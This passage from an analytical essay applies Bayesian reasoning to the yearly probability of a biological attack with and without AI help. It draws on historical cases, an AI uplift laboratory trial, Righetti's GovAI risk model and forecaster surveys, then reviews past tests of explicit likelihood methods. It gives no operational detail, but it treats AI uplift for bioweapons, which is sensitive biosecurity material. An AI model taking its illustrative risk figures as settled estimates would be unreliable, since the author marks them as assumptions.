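| Knowledge predicts 1 or 3, with even chances | 0.32 | 3.6% | 74.6% | 21.8% |

If the knowledge hypothesis predicts a threefold uplift, the trial favours skill over knowledge by 11.6 dB, more than the 8.8 dB from the whole case record. If it predicts a doubling, the trial favours skill by only 2.2 dB. The trial barely distinguishes skill from organisation in any version. Its 0.4 dB in favour of organisation depends on the difference between two rough predictions.

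The last row assumes a 50% chance that mid-2025 models could not supply the missing knowledge, in which case AI would have made no difference even if knowledge was the main obstacle. This is the most defensible of the three rows because bad instruction would not help a novice who needs good instruction, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice on one of the tasks. If the knowledge hypothesis is true, the trial raises the probability that the models could not supply the knowledge from 50% to about 90%.

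This version can also include studies of written and computer-based work in the calculation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices scored 0.78 on one coding task with AI and 0.17 without it, and on many of the tests AI brought them close to human experts or past them. These results alone are not evidence about what stops small groups that have no AI. But they suggest that the models could supply knowledge, which makes the modest laboratory result harder to reconcile with the knowledge hypothesis. If they lower the probability that the models could not supply knowledge from 50% to 20%, the probability of the knowledge hypothesis falls from 3.6% to 1.9%. If the wrong advice found by Rodriguez and colleagues instead raises the first probability from 50% to 80%, the second rises to 5.2%. Their finding deserves more weight here because it comes from the trial itself.

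Splitting a hypothesis in this way can change its prior by accident. *Final Words* gives an example in which every possible causal relation is equally probable, so the chance that one thing has a positive effect on another is 25%. Adding an intermediate step, again with every relation equally probable, lowers that chance to 12.5% without any new evidence. In the worked example, the two versions of the knowledge hypothesis have to share its original prior of one third. If an analyst instead gave a quarter each to four hypotheses (the two knowledge versions, skill, and organisation), the prior for knowledge would rise from one third to one half, and its combined posterior from 3.6% to 6.9%.

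All three versions use the case evidence at full weight. Halving the case weights in decibels gives about 8% for knowledge, 59% for skill and 33% for organisation in the even-chance version.

### Why the predictions have to come first

Suppose a defender of the knowledge hypothesis waits for the result before saying what the hypothesis predicts. She can then argue that mid-2025 models were decent but unreliable teachers, so the hypothesis predicts an uplift of about 1.4. The likelihood is then 1, and the probability of the knowledge hypothesis rises from 9.5% to 10.4%. If she had predicted a threefold uplift beforehand, it would have fallen to 0.7%.

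Her argument may be right, but being free to make it afterwards gains her 12 dB, again more than the whole case record provides as evidence about knowledge and skill. A defender of the skill hypothesis could do the same, but would gain only 0.5 dB because her own prediction was already close.

Before a trial begins, the analyst should write down the uplift that each hypothesis predicts for a named outcome and how far the result could reasonably differ from it. She should also specify what evidence would show that the models could not supply the knowledge, such as a review of their advice by experts who don't know which participants succeeded. Giving each prediction a range makes the test less strict. If the true uplift could plausibly be from about half to nearly twice the predicted figure (a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale), a knowledge hypothesis centred on an uplift of 3 keeps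 a probability of 2.4% instead of 0.7%.

The predictions in the worked example fail this standard because the trial's result was already public. They show how the calculation works, but they are not a fair test of the hypotheses. The next laboratory trial could provide a fair test.

### From states and large groups to small ones

All of these calculations move evidence from one setting to another. According to *Mixing Models*, this requires one larger model that covers every setting and includes everything that makes the causal relationships differ between them. In a numerical example from *External validity and inference aggregation*, the average effect of a treatment is about 0.32 in one setting and 0.57 in another, but among cases that share a particular background condition, it is 0.81 in both. A researcher who has measured the effect in one setting can predict it in the other by finding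 out how common the condition is there. Without that information, the prediction rightly becomes very uncertain.

For the historical cases, the obvious conditions to include are money, staff and training. If a state with all three struggled with the practical work, a small group would probably struggle more. But skill may not be the small group's *main* obstacle, because the group may also lack knowledge that state programmes already had. Suppose, for illustration, that a state programme has a 90% chance of having the knowledge, a 20% chance of mastering the practical work and an 80% chance of staying organised. Its largest obstacle is skill. If a small group's chances are 10%, 15% and 30%, it is worse than the state at the practical work, but its largest obstacle is knowledge. Removing that obstacle would raise its chance of success tenfold, while removing the skill obstacle would raise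 it less than sevenfold.

An analyst who finds this convincing can leave out the state programmes. With the other illustrative inputs unchanged and the even-chance version of the knowledge hypothesis, the combined posterior is 63% for skill, 28% for organisation and 9% for knowledge. Skill is still the most probable hypothesis, supported by the Aum and anthrax letters cases.

### From a supervised laboratory to real conditions

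Whether the trial's result carries over to groups outside a supervised laboratory depends partly on whether the analyst states it as a ratio or a difference. Suppose AI raises success at the bench from 5% to 7%, and one real group in five holds together long enough to reach the bench. AI then raises a real group's overall chance of success from 1% to 1.4%. The ratio is still 1.4, but the difference has shrunk from 2 percentage points to 0.4. The ratio therefore carries over better, so the worked example uses it.

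Even the ratio holds only if AI does not affect the other obstacles, and if the groups that overcome them would gain as much from AI as the trial's participants did. Both assumptions are questionable. An AI system that lets one person do the work of three would also make organisation easier, so the trial would understate its effect. On the other hand, the groups that reach the laboratory stage may be those with trained members, who might need AI less. Hong and colleagues measured participants' experience of biology on a 30-point scale, and the trial's two arms averaged 4.3 and 4.6. The trial therefore provides very little information about people who would score 20, and adjusting for training cannot make up for this.

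More trials in different settings would help. In another simulation in *Mixing Models*, analysing ten countries together in one model, with 50 observations from each, reduces the typical error in the countries' estimated effects by 65% compared with analysing each country alone. The model also estimates how much the effects vary, which an analyst needs to predict the effect somewhere new. With a single laboratory trial of novices, the analyst has to assume that variation.

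### From mid-2025 models to later ones

The trial keeps its value as evidence about the obstacles when better models appear, because it shows what happened when people received a particular amount of help, and the hypotheses concern a world without AI. But its estimate of how much AI helps goes out of date with every model release.

Tests of newer models' advice could partly update that report without another trial, just as a researcher can predict an effect in a new setting by knowing how common a background condition is there. This works only if the quality of the advice is all that has changed. If people have also learned to use AI better, or models now carry out whole stages of the work themselves, the tests won't measure all of the difference.

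A new trial would be better, and how much it changes an analyst's conclusions depends on how they interpreted the old one. A second trial, just as precise, might test newer models whose advice experts have checked and find a threefold uplift, with the three hypotheses still predicting uplifts of 3, 1.2 and 1.5. If the analyst had allowed an even chance that the mid-2025 models could not supply the knowledge, the probability of the knowledge hypothesis would rise from 3.6% to 51%, and the analyst would now think that knowledge was probably the main obstacle. If the analyst had assumed that those models could supply it, the probability would rise from 0.7% to only 16%, and the analyst would still favour organisation.

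## Turning the result into a yearly probability of attack

The yearly probability of an attack depends on how many groups try to make a biological weapon and what share of them succeed. An analyst who is 75% sure that hands-on skill is the main obstacle still does not know how likely an attack is, because skill could be the main obstacle whether one small group tries each decade or fifty groups try each year. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for GovAI, is the nearest published attempt to estimate both the number of groups and their success rate for AI-assisted attacks.

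### Six numbers multiplied together

Righetti considers a narrower event than the worked example does. The attacker must be one person, or a group of at most five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The attack must start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Neither Aum Shinrikyo nor the anthrax letters would qualify.

He starts with the number of people who have the education and money to make an attempt. He multiplies this by the share who could build a known virus in a working laboratory, and by the share of those who could also do it in real conditions, setting up in secret and avoiding the police. He then multiplies by the share who would try in a given year and by the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, which gives a yearly probability. Finally, he multiplies that probability by the sixth number, deaths per epidemic,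 to get expected deaths.

The table shows his central values for three groups. Arrows mark what he changes if AI crosses two thresholds, and the last row follows from the rows above it:

| | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could build the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
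| Of those, could do it in real conditions | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

(Some of Righetti's tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his totals work only if it is the share who succeed.)

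AI crosses the laboratory threshold if, in a randomised trial, it raises the share of graduates who can build a specified virus within three months by ten percentage points. It crosses the planning threshold if judges rate graduates' AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The rounded values in the table add up to a yearly attack probability of 0.16% if AI crosses neither threshold and 1.14% if it crosses both. Righetti's own figures, from simulations that draw each input at random from its range, are 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.0% (0.15% to 13%).

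Less than half of that increase comes from the effect that an uplift trial would measure. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate, from 1% to 11%, takes the total from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that such a system would double the biologists' success rate and multiply other people's by ten, which brings the total to 0.69%. The rest comes from his assumption that people without doctorates would be twice as likely to try if they knew AI had improved their chances. The planning threshold has no visible effect, because he assumes that better help with planning would roughly offset the lower average ability of the people who newly reach that stage.

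### Where the numbers come from

The evidence is strongest for the first and last quantities in the model, the number of people and the likely number of deaths. The first comes from education and income statistics, mostly American, and the last from natural pandemics. The quantities in between come from case histories, interviews, a survey and *reference classes*, which are sets of comparable events with a known frequency.

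The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed about the chance of laboratory success. Some thought a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could manage with online help. The only published estimate he found put the chance at 0 to 5% for novices and 55 to 75% for highly skilled people. Survey answers implied about 1% for graduates and 11% for biologists. He settled on 1% and 20%.

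Righetti also concludes from past plots that about half of people give up each time the required effort doubles, so only about 8% of those willing to spend a month would last a year. Most of the graduates' present chance of success therefore comes from the few who persist. To raise their overall success rate much, AI would have to help people who would otherwise stop after three to six months.

To estimate the chance of success in real conditions, he consulted a database of non-state attempts to acquire unconventional weapons, in which 10 of the 48 individuals who sought biological ones obtained them. He compared this with 23 elaborate heists, of which 18 succeeded, and with 32 plots against American presidents, of which two injured the target. He then raised the rate for novices, because anyone who has already succeeded in the laboratory is probably unusually capable. He writes that he raised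 it to 50%, but his tables use 26%. If he had used 50% for both groups without doctorates, the total after AI crosses the thresholds would be about 2.0% instead of 1.14%.

Intention is even harder to estimate. The case records suggest that about two science graduates in thirty years might have chosen an epidemic weapon, or 0.01 per million graduates per year. Plots against presidents suggest a rate of 0.1, and some survey answers went as high as 100. Righetti chose 0.03. He puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20%, based largely on private conversations whose details he considers too sensitive to share.

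### Overall judgement instead of likelihood ratios

At each step Righetti lists several estimates and picks a value that seems right given all of them. He never asks how probable a piece of evidence would be if the true value were high or low. This lets him use evidence that would be almost impossible to weigh formally. For example, nobody can say how probable a record of successful heists would be under different rates of laboratory secrecy. He can also allow for known faults in the data, such as plots that the police never made public. The result is simple enough that readers can change any number in an online version and see the effect.

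The drawback is that nobody can work out how much each piece of evidence counted. Aum Shinrikyo appears in the discussions of persistence, real conditions and intention, so a reader cannot tell whether one failure has lowered the total more than once. Righetti treats the survey answers on intention as an upper bound partly because some of them "seem unreasonably high to me". He may be right, but to give a likelihood ratio he would have to state how much more likely such answers are if the true rate is high than if it is low. For illustration, experts might give such high answers 80% of the time if the true rate were high and 40% of the time if it were low. The survey would then favour the high rate by a factor of two, or 3 dB, which is weak evidence but not zero.

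The model also has no rule for updating its numbers when new evidence arrives. After the laboratory trial reported by Hong and colleagues, someone has to decide whether 1% is still the right success rate for graduates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has the same limitation, since it relies on experts to estimate how each level of AI capability would change each number in a risk model.

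Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% a year at present and 0.6% with both thresholds crossed. A GovAI web summary of the report attributes these estimates to Righetti. The reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning before they answered, which makes the agreement weaker support for his model. Even so, some of their individual 90% ranges did not overlap.

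### What forecasters expect

The survey *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), informed five of Righetti's six numbers. He also helped to write it, so the two sources are not independent. In the survey, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test.

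The superforecasters' answers were similar, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the survey. The experts also estimated that the risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to build a specified virus. They estimated that this would fall to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders.

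Most respondents expected AI to pass the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025. Their own answers imply how unlikely they thought this was. If a forecaster gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% given the capability, the chance of the capability cannot be more than 20%, since 0.2 × 1.5% already comes to 0.3% even if the risk without it is zero. (Medians from different people need not fit together in this way, but each person's answers should.)

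Taken at face value, the conditional forecasts mean that the experts should have raised their estimate to about 1.5% once they learned of the result. A later survey gives some reason to doubt that they would have. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists some months after AI had passed the test. The respondents' median estimate was again 0.3% for the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. This may be because the two samples differ or because some respondents did not know about the test. But people may also be less concerned about a capability once it exists than they expected to be.

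Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results of the laboratory trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a change of 1.8 dB, though respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory thus roughly doubled the forecast risk. Respondents did not expect such a result soon. Their median prediction for the success rate of the group with AI was 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

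The answers behind all these medians varied widely. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The medians also concern a different event from Righetti's, because "human-caused" covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a likelihood ratio

The 1.5% is the forecaster's posterior probability of an epidemic if AI has a certain capability. It already includes the forecaster's prior and whatever the forecaster thinks of Aum, the Soviet programme and the anthrax letters, so an analyst who multiplies it into a calculation that has weighed those cases will count them twice. Dividing 1.5% by 0.3% gives 5, which for a rare event is roughly the factor by which learning of the capability should multiply that forecaster's own odds. An analyst who enters that 5 as 7 dB of evidence from a capable AI model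 is treating the posterior as a likelihood.

The factor of 5 also doesn't fit the worked example, because it compares worlds with and without an epidemic in 2028, while the worked example compares three hypotheses (knowledge, skill and organisation). Like the other written tests, a virology test result provides close to 0 dB of evidence for any of those three over the others.

The conditional forecast also does not isolate the effect of the capability it names. When forecasters are told that AI will outperform virologists by early 2026, they learn that AI is advancing quickly in general, and they may raise their estimates because of other things such a system could do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* instructs its experts to consider what broader capabilities they can infer from a test result.

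Conditional forecasts and likelihood ratios can still work together. The likelihood ratio shows how probable it is that the condition holds, and the forecast gives the risk if it does. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst began with even odds that mid-2025 models had crossed Righetti's two thresholds, and accepts his figures of 0.15% and 1.05% (before rounding). The starting estimate is the average, 0.6%. The laboratory trial favoured no uplift over a ten-point gain by about 44 to 1, which lowers the probability that the models had crossed the thresholds to 1/45, or 2.2%. The estimate becomes

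0.978 × 0.15% + 0.022 × 1.05% = 0.17%.

The trial's tasks were only harmless substitutes for the work his threshold describes, so a ratio of 44 to 1 is probably too strong. An analyst who agrees can lower the ratio without changing the forecast.

### Finishing the worked example

The worked example uses an illustrative yearly probability of attack under each hypothesis. For 2027, with AI help, the probabilities are 1.0% if knowledge is the main obstacle, 0.2% if skill is and 0.15% if organisation is. The probability is highest under knowledge because an AI system can supply explanations more easily than practice or loyal colleagues.

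The overall probability is the average of the three rates, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis. With the posterior that the causal model gave after both the cases and the trial, allowing an even chance that mid-2025 models could not supply the missing knowledge, it is

0.036 × 1.0% + 0.746 × 0.2% + 0.218 × 0.15% = 0.22%.

The table shows the illustrative result at each stage. The last column repeats the calculation with a rate of 0.5% under skill:

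| | Knowledge | Skill | Organisation | Yearly probability | If the skill rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priors | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.45% | 0.55% |
| After the cases | 9.5% | 71.4% | 19.0% | 0.27% | 0.48% |
| After the cases and the trial | 3.6% | 74.6% | 21.8% | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| The same, with cases at half weight | 7.7% | 58.9% | 33.3% | 0.25% | 0.42% |

The evidence halves the estimate, from 0.45% to 0.22%, because it moves probability away from the hypothesis with the highest rate. Raising one assumed rate from 0.2% to 0.5% doubles the final estimate to 0.44%. With that higher rate, the evidence lowers the estimate only from 0.55% to 0.44%, because the hypotheses' rates are closer together. If all three rates were equal, evidence about obstacles could not change the estimate.

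Neither the historical cases nor the trial determines these rates. A yearly rate of 0.2% could mean one serious attempt every ten years with a 2% chance of success, or one every year with a 0.2% chance. Nobody knows how many attempts are missing from the historical record, and the trial estimates how much AI multiplies the chance of success but not what that chance is without AI.

The absence of attacks is weak evidence here too. At a constant rate of 0.2% a year, the chance of no attack in the 24 years from 2002 to 2025 is 95%, and at 1% it is 79%. The record makes rates above about 12% hard to believe, but it cannot distinguish 0.2% from 0.5%.

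The target question also covered the probability without AI help. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 3 under knowledge, 1.2 under skill and 1.5 under organisation, and does not change the number of attempts, the rates without AI are 0.33%, 0.17% and 0.10%. Weighted by the same posterior, these average 0.16%, so AI accounts for about 0.06 percentage points of the illustrative 0.22%. AI's share is probably the least reliable figure in the example. It would be larger if AI led more people to try, as Righetti assumes, and no trial of paid volunteers could detect that effect.

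Righetti's estimates provide an outside check. The worked example covers every attack that he counts, as well as attacks by larger groups and attacks with much smaller death tolls. To be consistent, anyone who accepts his 0.15% for a lone actor's epidemic must therefore put the worked example's probability at least that high. The illustrative 0.16% without AI is barely above that, which suggests that the chosen rates are low by his standards.

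### Reporting a range and what drives it

A reader who sees only "0.22%" cannot tell which of a dozen judgements to argue with. The simplest remedy is to vary each input in turn and report how far the answer moves. All the figures are illustrative:

| Input | Change | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three rates together | One third to three times | 0.07% to 0.65% |
| Rate under skill | 0.07% to 0.6% | 0.12% to 0.52% |
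| Rate under knowledge | 0.33% to 3% | 0.19% to 0.29% |
| Rate under organisation | 0.05% to 0.45% | 0.20% to 0.28% |
| Weight of the cases | Full to none | 0.22% to 0.29% |
| Uplift predicted by the knowledge hypothesis | 3 or 2 | 0.19% or 0.24% |

The number of attempts, in the top row, matters most because an error in it affects all three rates at once. The rate under skill comes next, since skill has three quarters of the probability. Dropping the historical cases, as some critics would like to do, raises the yearly probability by about a third. The cases are still useful because they are the main reason the rate under skill matters so much and the rate under knowledge so little.

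A credible interval has to include uncertainty about the rates as well as about the hypotheses. Righetti's 90% intervals for intention among biologists and graduates span a factor of 100. Suppose, for illustration, that all three rates are multiplied by one unknown factor, lognormally distributed with a mean of 1 and a 90% interval of that width. The yearly probability then has a 90% interval from about 0.007% to 0.8%. If the factor's 90% interval is only ninefold, the yearly probability's interval shrinks to between 0.05% and 0.56%. The width therefore comes mostly from an assumption about attempts, and more case histories or trials of the same kind would barely narrow it.

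The analyst also has to say whether the central figure is a mean or a median. In the wider of these two distributions, the median is only 0.07%, but the mean is 0.22% because a small chance of a much higher rate raises it. The mean is the right figure for the probability that an attack happens. For example, if yearly rates of 0.1% and 1.9% are equally likely, the probability of an attack in a year is 1%. Righetti's 0.15% appears to be a median. If his uncertainty has the same general shape, the matching mean is about 0.35%, rising to about 2.6% after AI crosses the thresholds. Two analysts with identical beliefs could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of two or three if one gives the median and the other the mean.

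For the worked example, a usable report would fit in a few lines:

The illustrative probability of an attack in 2027 is 0.22% (mean; 90% interval 0.007% to 0.8%), compared with 0.16% without AI help. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the number of serious attempts, which we assumed. Evidence from historical cases and an uplift trial lowered the mean from 0.45% to 0.22%. If the rate under the skill hypothesis were 0.5% instead of 0.2%, the mean would be 0.44%.

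## Checking the analysis: what earlier uses of explicit likelihoods show

The yearly probability in the worked example depends on a dozen numbers that somebody had to judge. Since the 1960s, psychologists and intelligence agencies have tested whether people who judge likelihoods explicitly reach better conclusions. Their results support having a computer do the arithmetic, but give much less reason to trust the likelihood ratios people supply.

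### Ward Edwards's imaginary 1975

The psychologist Ward Edwards proposed that people should judge likelihood ratios and a computer should combine them. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) reports his test of the idea for the US Air Force. His team invented a simplified world set in 1975 and taught 34 students its history and politics over about ten hours. The students played duty officers at the Pentagon. They worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 reports from spies, radar and satellites, and compared five possible conflicts with continued peace. Every scenario began at odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace over each conflict.

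Eight students gave a likelihood ratio for each report and each conflict, and a computer multiplied them. The other students combined the evidence in their heads and stated odds, probabilities or a fair price for insurance against each war. When the computer's odds reached 99 to 1 for a war, the students who estimated odds directly had typically reached only 4 to 1, and those who priced insurance 1.9 to 1. The groups agreed closely about which way the evidence pointed.

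Edwards counted the larger odds as better performance because people usually adjust their estimates too little in response to evidence. In an earlier experiment, people watched poker chips being drawn from a bag and estimated the probability that a given colour was in the majority. Even when 25 more chips of one colour had been drawn, they put the probability at 80 to 90%, when it was more than 99.99%. But nobody could say what the right odds were in the imaginary 1975. Edwards had also chosen reports that were mostly unrelated to one another, so multiplying their ratios was unlikely to count the same information twice. Historical evidence on biological weapons has not been selected this way, so multiplying its ratios could do so.

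A smaller experiment, part of Lawrence Phillips's doctoral research, did have a right answer. Six editors of a student newspaper judged whether each of 30 pairs of letters was more likely to begin or end a word in their own articles, and by what factor. A computer had counted the true frequencies. The editors then saw ten pairs, all drawn from the beginnings of words or all from the endings, and estimated the odds that they were beginnings rather than endings. Odds calculated from the editors' own ratios were about as accurate as one could hope, with some too extreme and others too cautious. The odds they estimated directly were much worse. This is good evidence for combining ratios mechanically, though it comes from six people judging a subject they knew very well.

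Edwards also tested whether seeing the running total affected how people judged the ratios. Eleven of the students took part. On a logarithmic scale, those who saw the total moved only about 65% as far as those who did not, and he concluded that they were partly choosing ratios to get the total they wanted. The groups were too small to measure the effect precisely, but hiding the total takes almost no effort.

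### The CIA's trials

In September 1969 the CIA tried the method to estimate whether the Soviet Union would attack China that month. According to Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, six analysts began with probabilities from 20% to 85%. Each week they listed the events that had influenced them. An organiser merged the lists, and each analyst judged how probable each event would be if an attack was coming and if it was not. They also gave a new intuitive estimate of the probability of an attack each week.

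No attack came, and for five of the six analysts the calculated probability had always been lower than the intuitive one. For the sixth, who had started at 85%, it was always higher. This single outcome is weak evidence that the method forecasts well, because any procedure that lowered most people's estimates would have looked just as good.

Fisk found a clearer benefit in the written record of each analyst's ratings. Before the trial, analysts had accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check the accusations. The ratings showed that one analyst considered the Soviet premier's visit to Peking irrelevant, while another took it as strong evidence against war, so they could discuss what the visit meant instead of accusing each other of overlooking it.

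The agency used a similar procedure between 1974 and 1976 for regular reports on possible wars, including one between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Schweitzer reports in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* that the calculations moved towards "no war" earlier than the analysts' intuitions did. None of the wars happened during the reporting periods, so he could not tell how the method would perform before an actual war.

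His account is more useful on how people behave. A coordinator circulated the merged evidence without saying who had contributed which item, and each analyst rated it alone. When the reports showed analysts' names beside the trend lines, a few of them chose ratings to steer the result. The editors then moved the names to a separate chart of personal hunches, and the manipulation almost stopped.

### Tests of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

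Intelligence agencies later adopted a similar-looking method, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a matrix with a row for each piece of evidence and a column for each hypothesis, and scores each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst then adds up only the negative scores and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. A hypothesis with four strongly supporting items and one strong contradiction therefore ranks below one with almost no support and a mild contradiction.

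Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) or to work as they liked. The analysts had to say which of four fictional tribes a captive belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in it. The ACH group was slightly less accurate, and its probabilities were less consistent with one another.

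In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the same analysts' written work. Nine of the 25 ACH users chose the most probable tribe, as did eight of the 24 analysts in the other group who gave a usable answer. Only three of the ACH users took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the 25 analysts in the other group.

Ignoring the tribes' sizes was a serious mistake in this task. By Bayes' rule, the captive has a 46% chance of belonging to the Conda, who make up 30% of the population, and an 8% chance of belonging to the Acanda, who make up 5%. If the tribes were the same size, the same 12 characteristics would make the Acanda the most probable, at 36% to the Conda's 33%, so an analyst who weighed the evidence perfectly but forgot the sizes would choose the least probable of the four tribes.

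*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) reports another comparison, using evidence of varying reliability, and again found no support for the claim that ACH improves probability judgments.

These tests show that filling in a matrix doesn't guarantee better reasoning. About two thirds of the analysts in each group chose the wrong tribe even though they had every number they needed, which fits Edwards's view that combining evidence is the step people do badly. The tests don't show that likelihood ratios fail, because they tested a scoring rule that discards priors and supporting evidence.

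Adjusting and averaging analysts' probabilities afterwards helped much more than analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability and then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. Training may also help. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, found that brief instruction brought 43 analysts' answers closer to those given by Bayes' rule, at least immediately afterwards.

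### The debate over the origin of COVID-19

Saar Wilf's company, Rootclaim, publishes Bayesian analyses of disputed events. Wilf bet $100,000 on its conclusion that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Peter Miller accepted the bet and argued that people caught the virus from animals at a market in Wuhan. Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024) describes three debate sessions before two judges, with three hours of questions per session. The judges decided for Miller in early 2024.

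Miller had calculated odds of more than 10²⁵ to 1 against a laboratory leak. In *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* (2024), Alexander reported that Miller had not meant these odds seriously, and blamed himself for giving readers the wrong impression. The odds therefore overstate the gap between the two sides, but serious estimates also differ enormously. *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19* (Levin, 2025) multiplies four Bayes factors of 2.3, 20, 27 and 12 to get 14,900 to 1 (42 dB) in favour of a laboratory leak. The judges reached the opposite verdict, although both sides rely on much of the same evidence.

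Different priors explain some of the disagreement. Rootclaim estimated that a very infectious virus created in a laboratory had about a one in five chance of leaking. Someone who thinks one in 100 is more realistic would divide the odds of a leak by 20. That is a change of 13 dB, less than a third of Levin's total. In *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman attributes the difficulty mainly to the likelihoods. He wrote that he did not know whether the conclusion was right.

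The likelihoods differ partly because people describe the evidence differently. The first officially confirmed patient was a vendor at the market, as were the next four patients and half of the next 40, and Miller offered this as evidence that the outbreak began there. Levin considered the pattern of vendor cases in time and space, and judged it 12 times more probable if the virus had leaked from a laboratory. The number of vendors among the early patients and the pattern of their cases are different observations that can favour different hypotheses, so an advocate can choose whichever suits the argument.

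An analyst can also describe the same evidence differently under each hypothesis. In *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Weissman alleges that researchers did this in a well-known genetic argument for an animal origin. He says they calculated how often two separate infections from animals would produce a broad range of viral family trees, but how often one infection would produce a much narrower range. Weissman favours a laboratory origin, so his account of an opponent's work needs checking, but the error he describes could easily be large. Suppose each hypothesis produces the broad result 30% of the time and the narrow one 3% of the time. Comparing the broad result under one hypothesis with the narrow result under the other would give 10 dB of evidence, when the correct figure is 0 dB.

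Dependence probably matters less to Levin's total. As he summarises them, his third and fourth factors are each conditional on the outbreak having begun in Wuhan, but neither is conditional on the other. If the fourth added nothing once the third was known, the total would fall to about 1,240 to 1. That is still overwhelming, so a critic would have to dispute the factors themselves.

Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, gives another explanation for why he lost. He says that Rootclaim made generous assumptions about the animal hypothesis and so never assigned evidence an extremely low probability under it, while Miller gave extreme numbers. When the judges could not decide between the two, they ended up in the middle, which favoured Miller. For example, suppose Rootclaim rates one item at 2 to 1 for a leak and Miller rates another at 1,000 to 1 against. A cautious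 judge might halve each weight, in decibels, to allow for uncertainty. The combined weight would still be 13.5 dB, or 22 to 1, in Miller's favour.

Wilf is right that splitting the difference rewards whoever exaggerates more. Averaging estimates in decibels is reasonable for colleagues who are all trying to be accurate, but advocates with $100,000 at stake have a reason to exaggerate. However, his explanation comes from the losing side, and it assumes that the judges could not assess the numbers on their merits. It also may be that an extreme ratio is correct.

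The origin of the virus is still in dispute, so nobody can check how accurate either side's likelihood ratios were. The debate shows that explicit numbers alone will not make people agree. It also supports Zaks's worry about inflated confidence, since multiplying a few ratios of 10 or 20 is enough to make a contested conclusion look certain.

### A procedure for reviewing the ratios

The experiments and the debate suggest a review with five steps:

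1. Agree on the wording of each hypothesis and observation before anyone assigns a number.
2. Have each analyst assign likelihood ratios alone, without seeing the running total or anybody else's ratios.
3. Have a coordinator who rates nothing set out the ratios item by item, without names.
4. Discuss only the largest gaps, starting with those that would change the final answer most.
5. Write down what each hypothesis predicts for the next trial.

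The table applies this to the worked example, with two imaginary analysts. The first uses the example's own likelihoods for the cases and thinks the knowledge hypothesis predicted a threefold uplift in the laboratory trial. The second accepts the critics' objections to the cases and thinks it predicted a doubling. All the weights are illustrative, and positive decibels favour skill:

| | Skill against knowledge: first analyst | Second analyst | Skill against organisation: first analyst | Second analyst |
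|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum's biological work failed | 3.0 dB | 0.8 dB | 0 dB | 0 dB |
| State programmes struggled to transfer weapons | 4.8 dB | 1.8 dB | 1.8 dB | 0 dB |
| FBI attributed the letters to one insider | 1.0 dB | 1.0 dB | 4.0 dB | 0 dB |
| Laboratory trial | 11.6 dB | 2.2 dB | −0.4 dB | −0.4 dB |

The two analysts differ most, by more than 9 dB, on the trial. They agree about what happened in the laboratory but disagree about what the knowledge hypothesis predicted. More historical research would not settle this, but discussing how good the AI models' advice was might.

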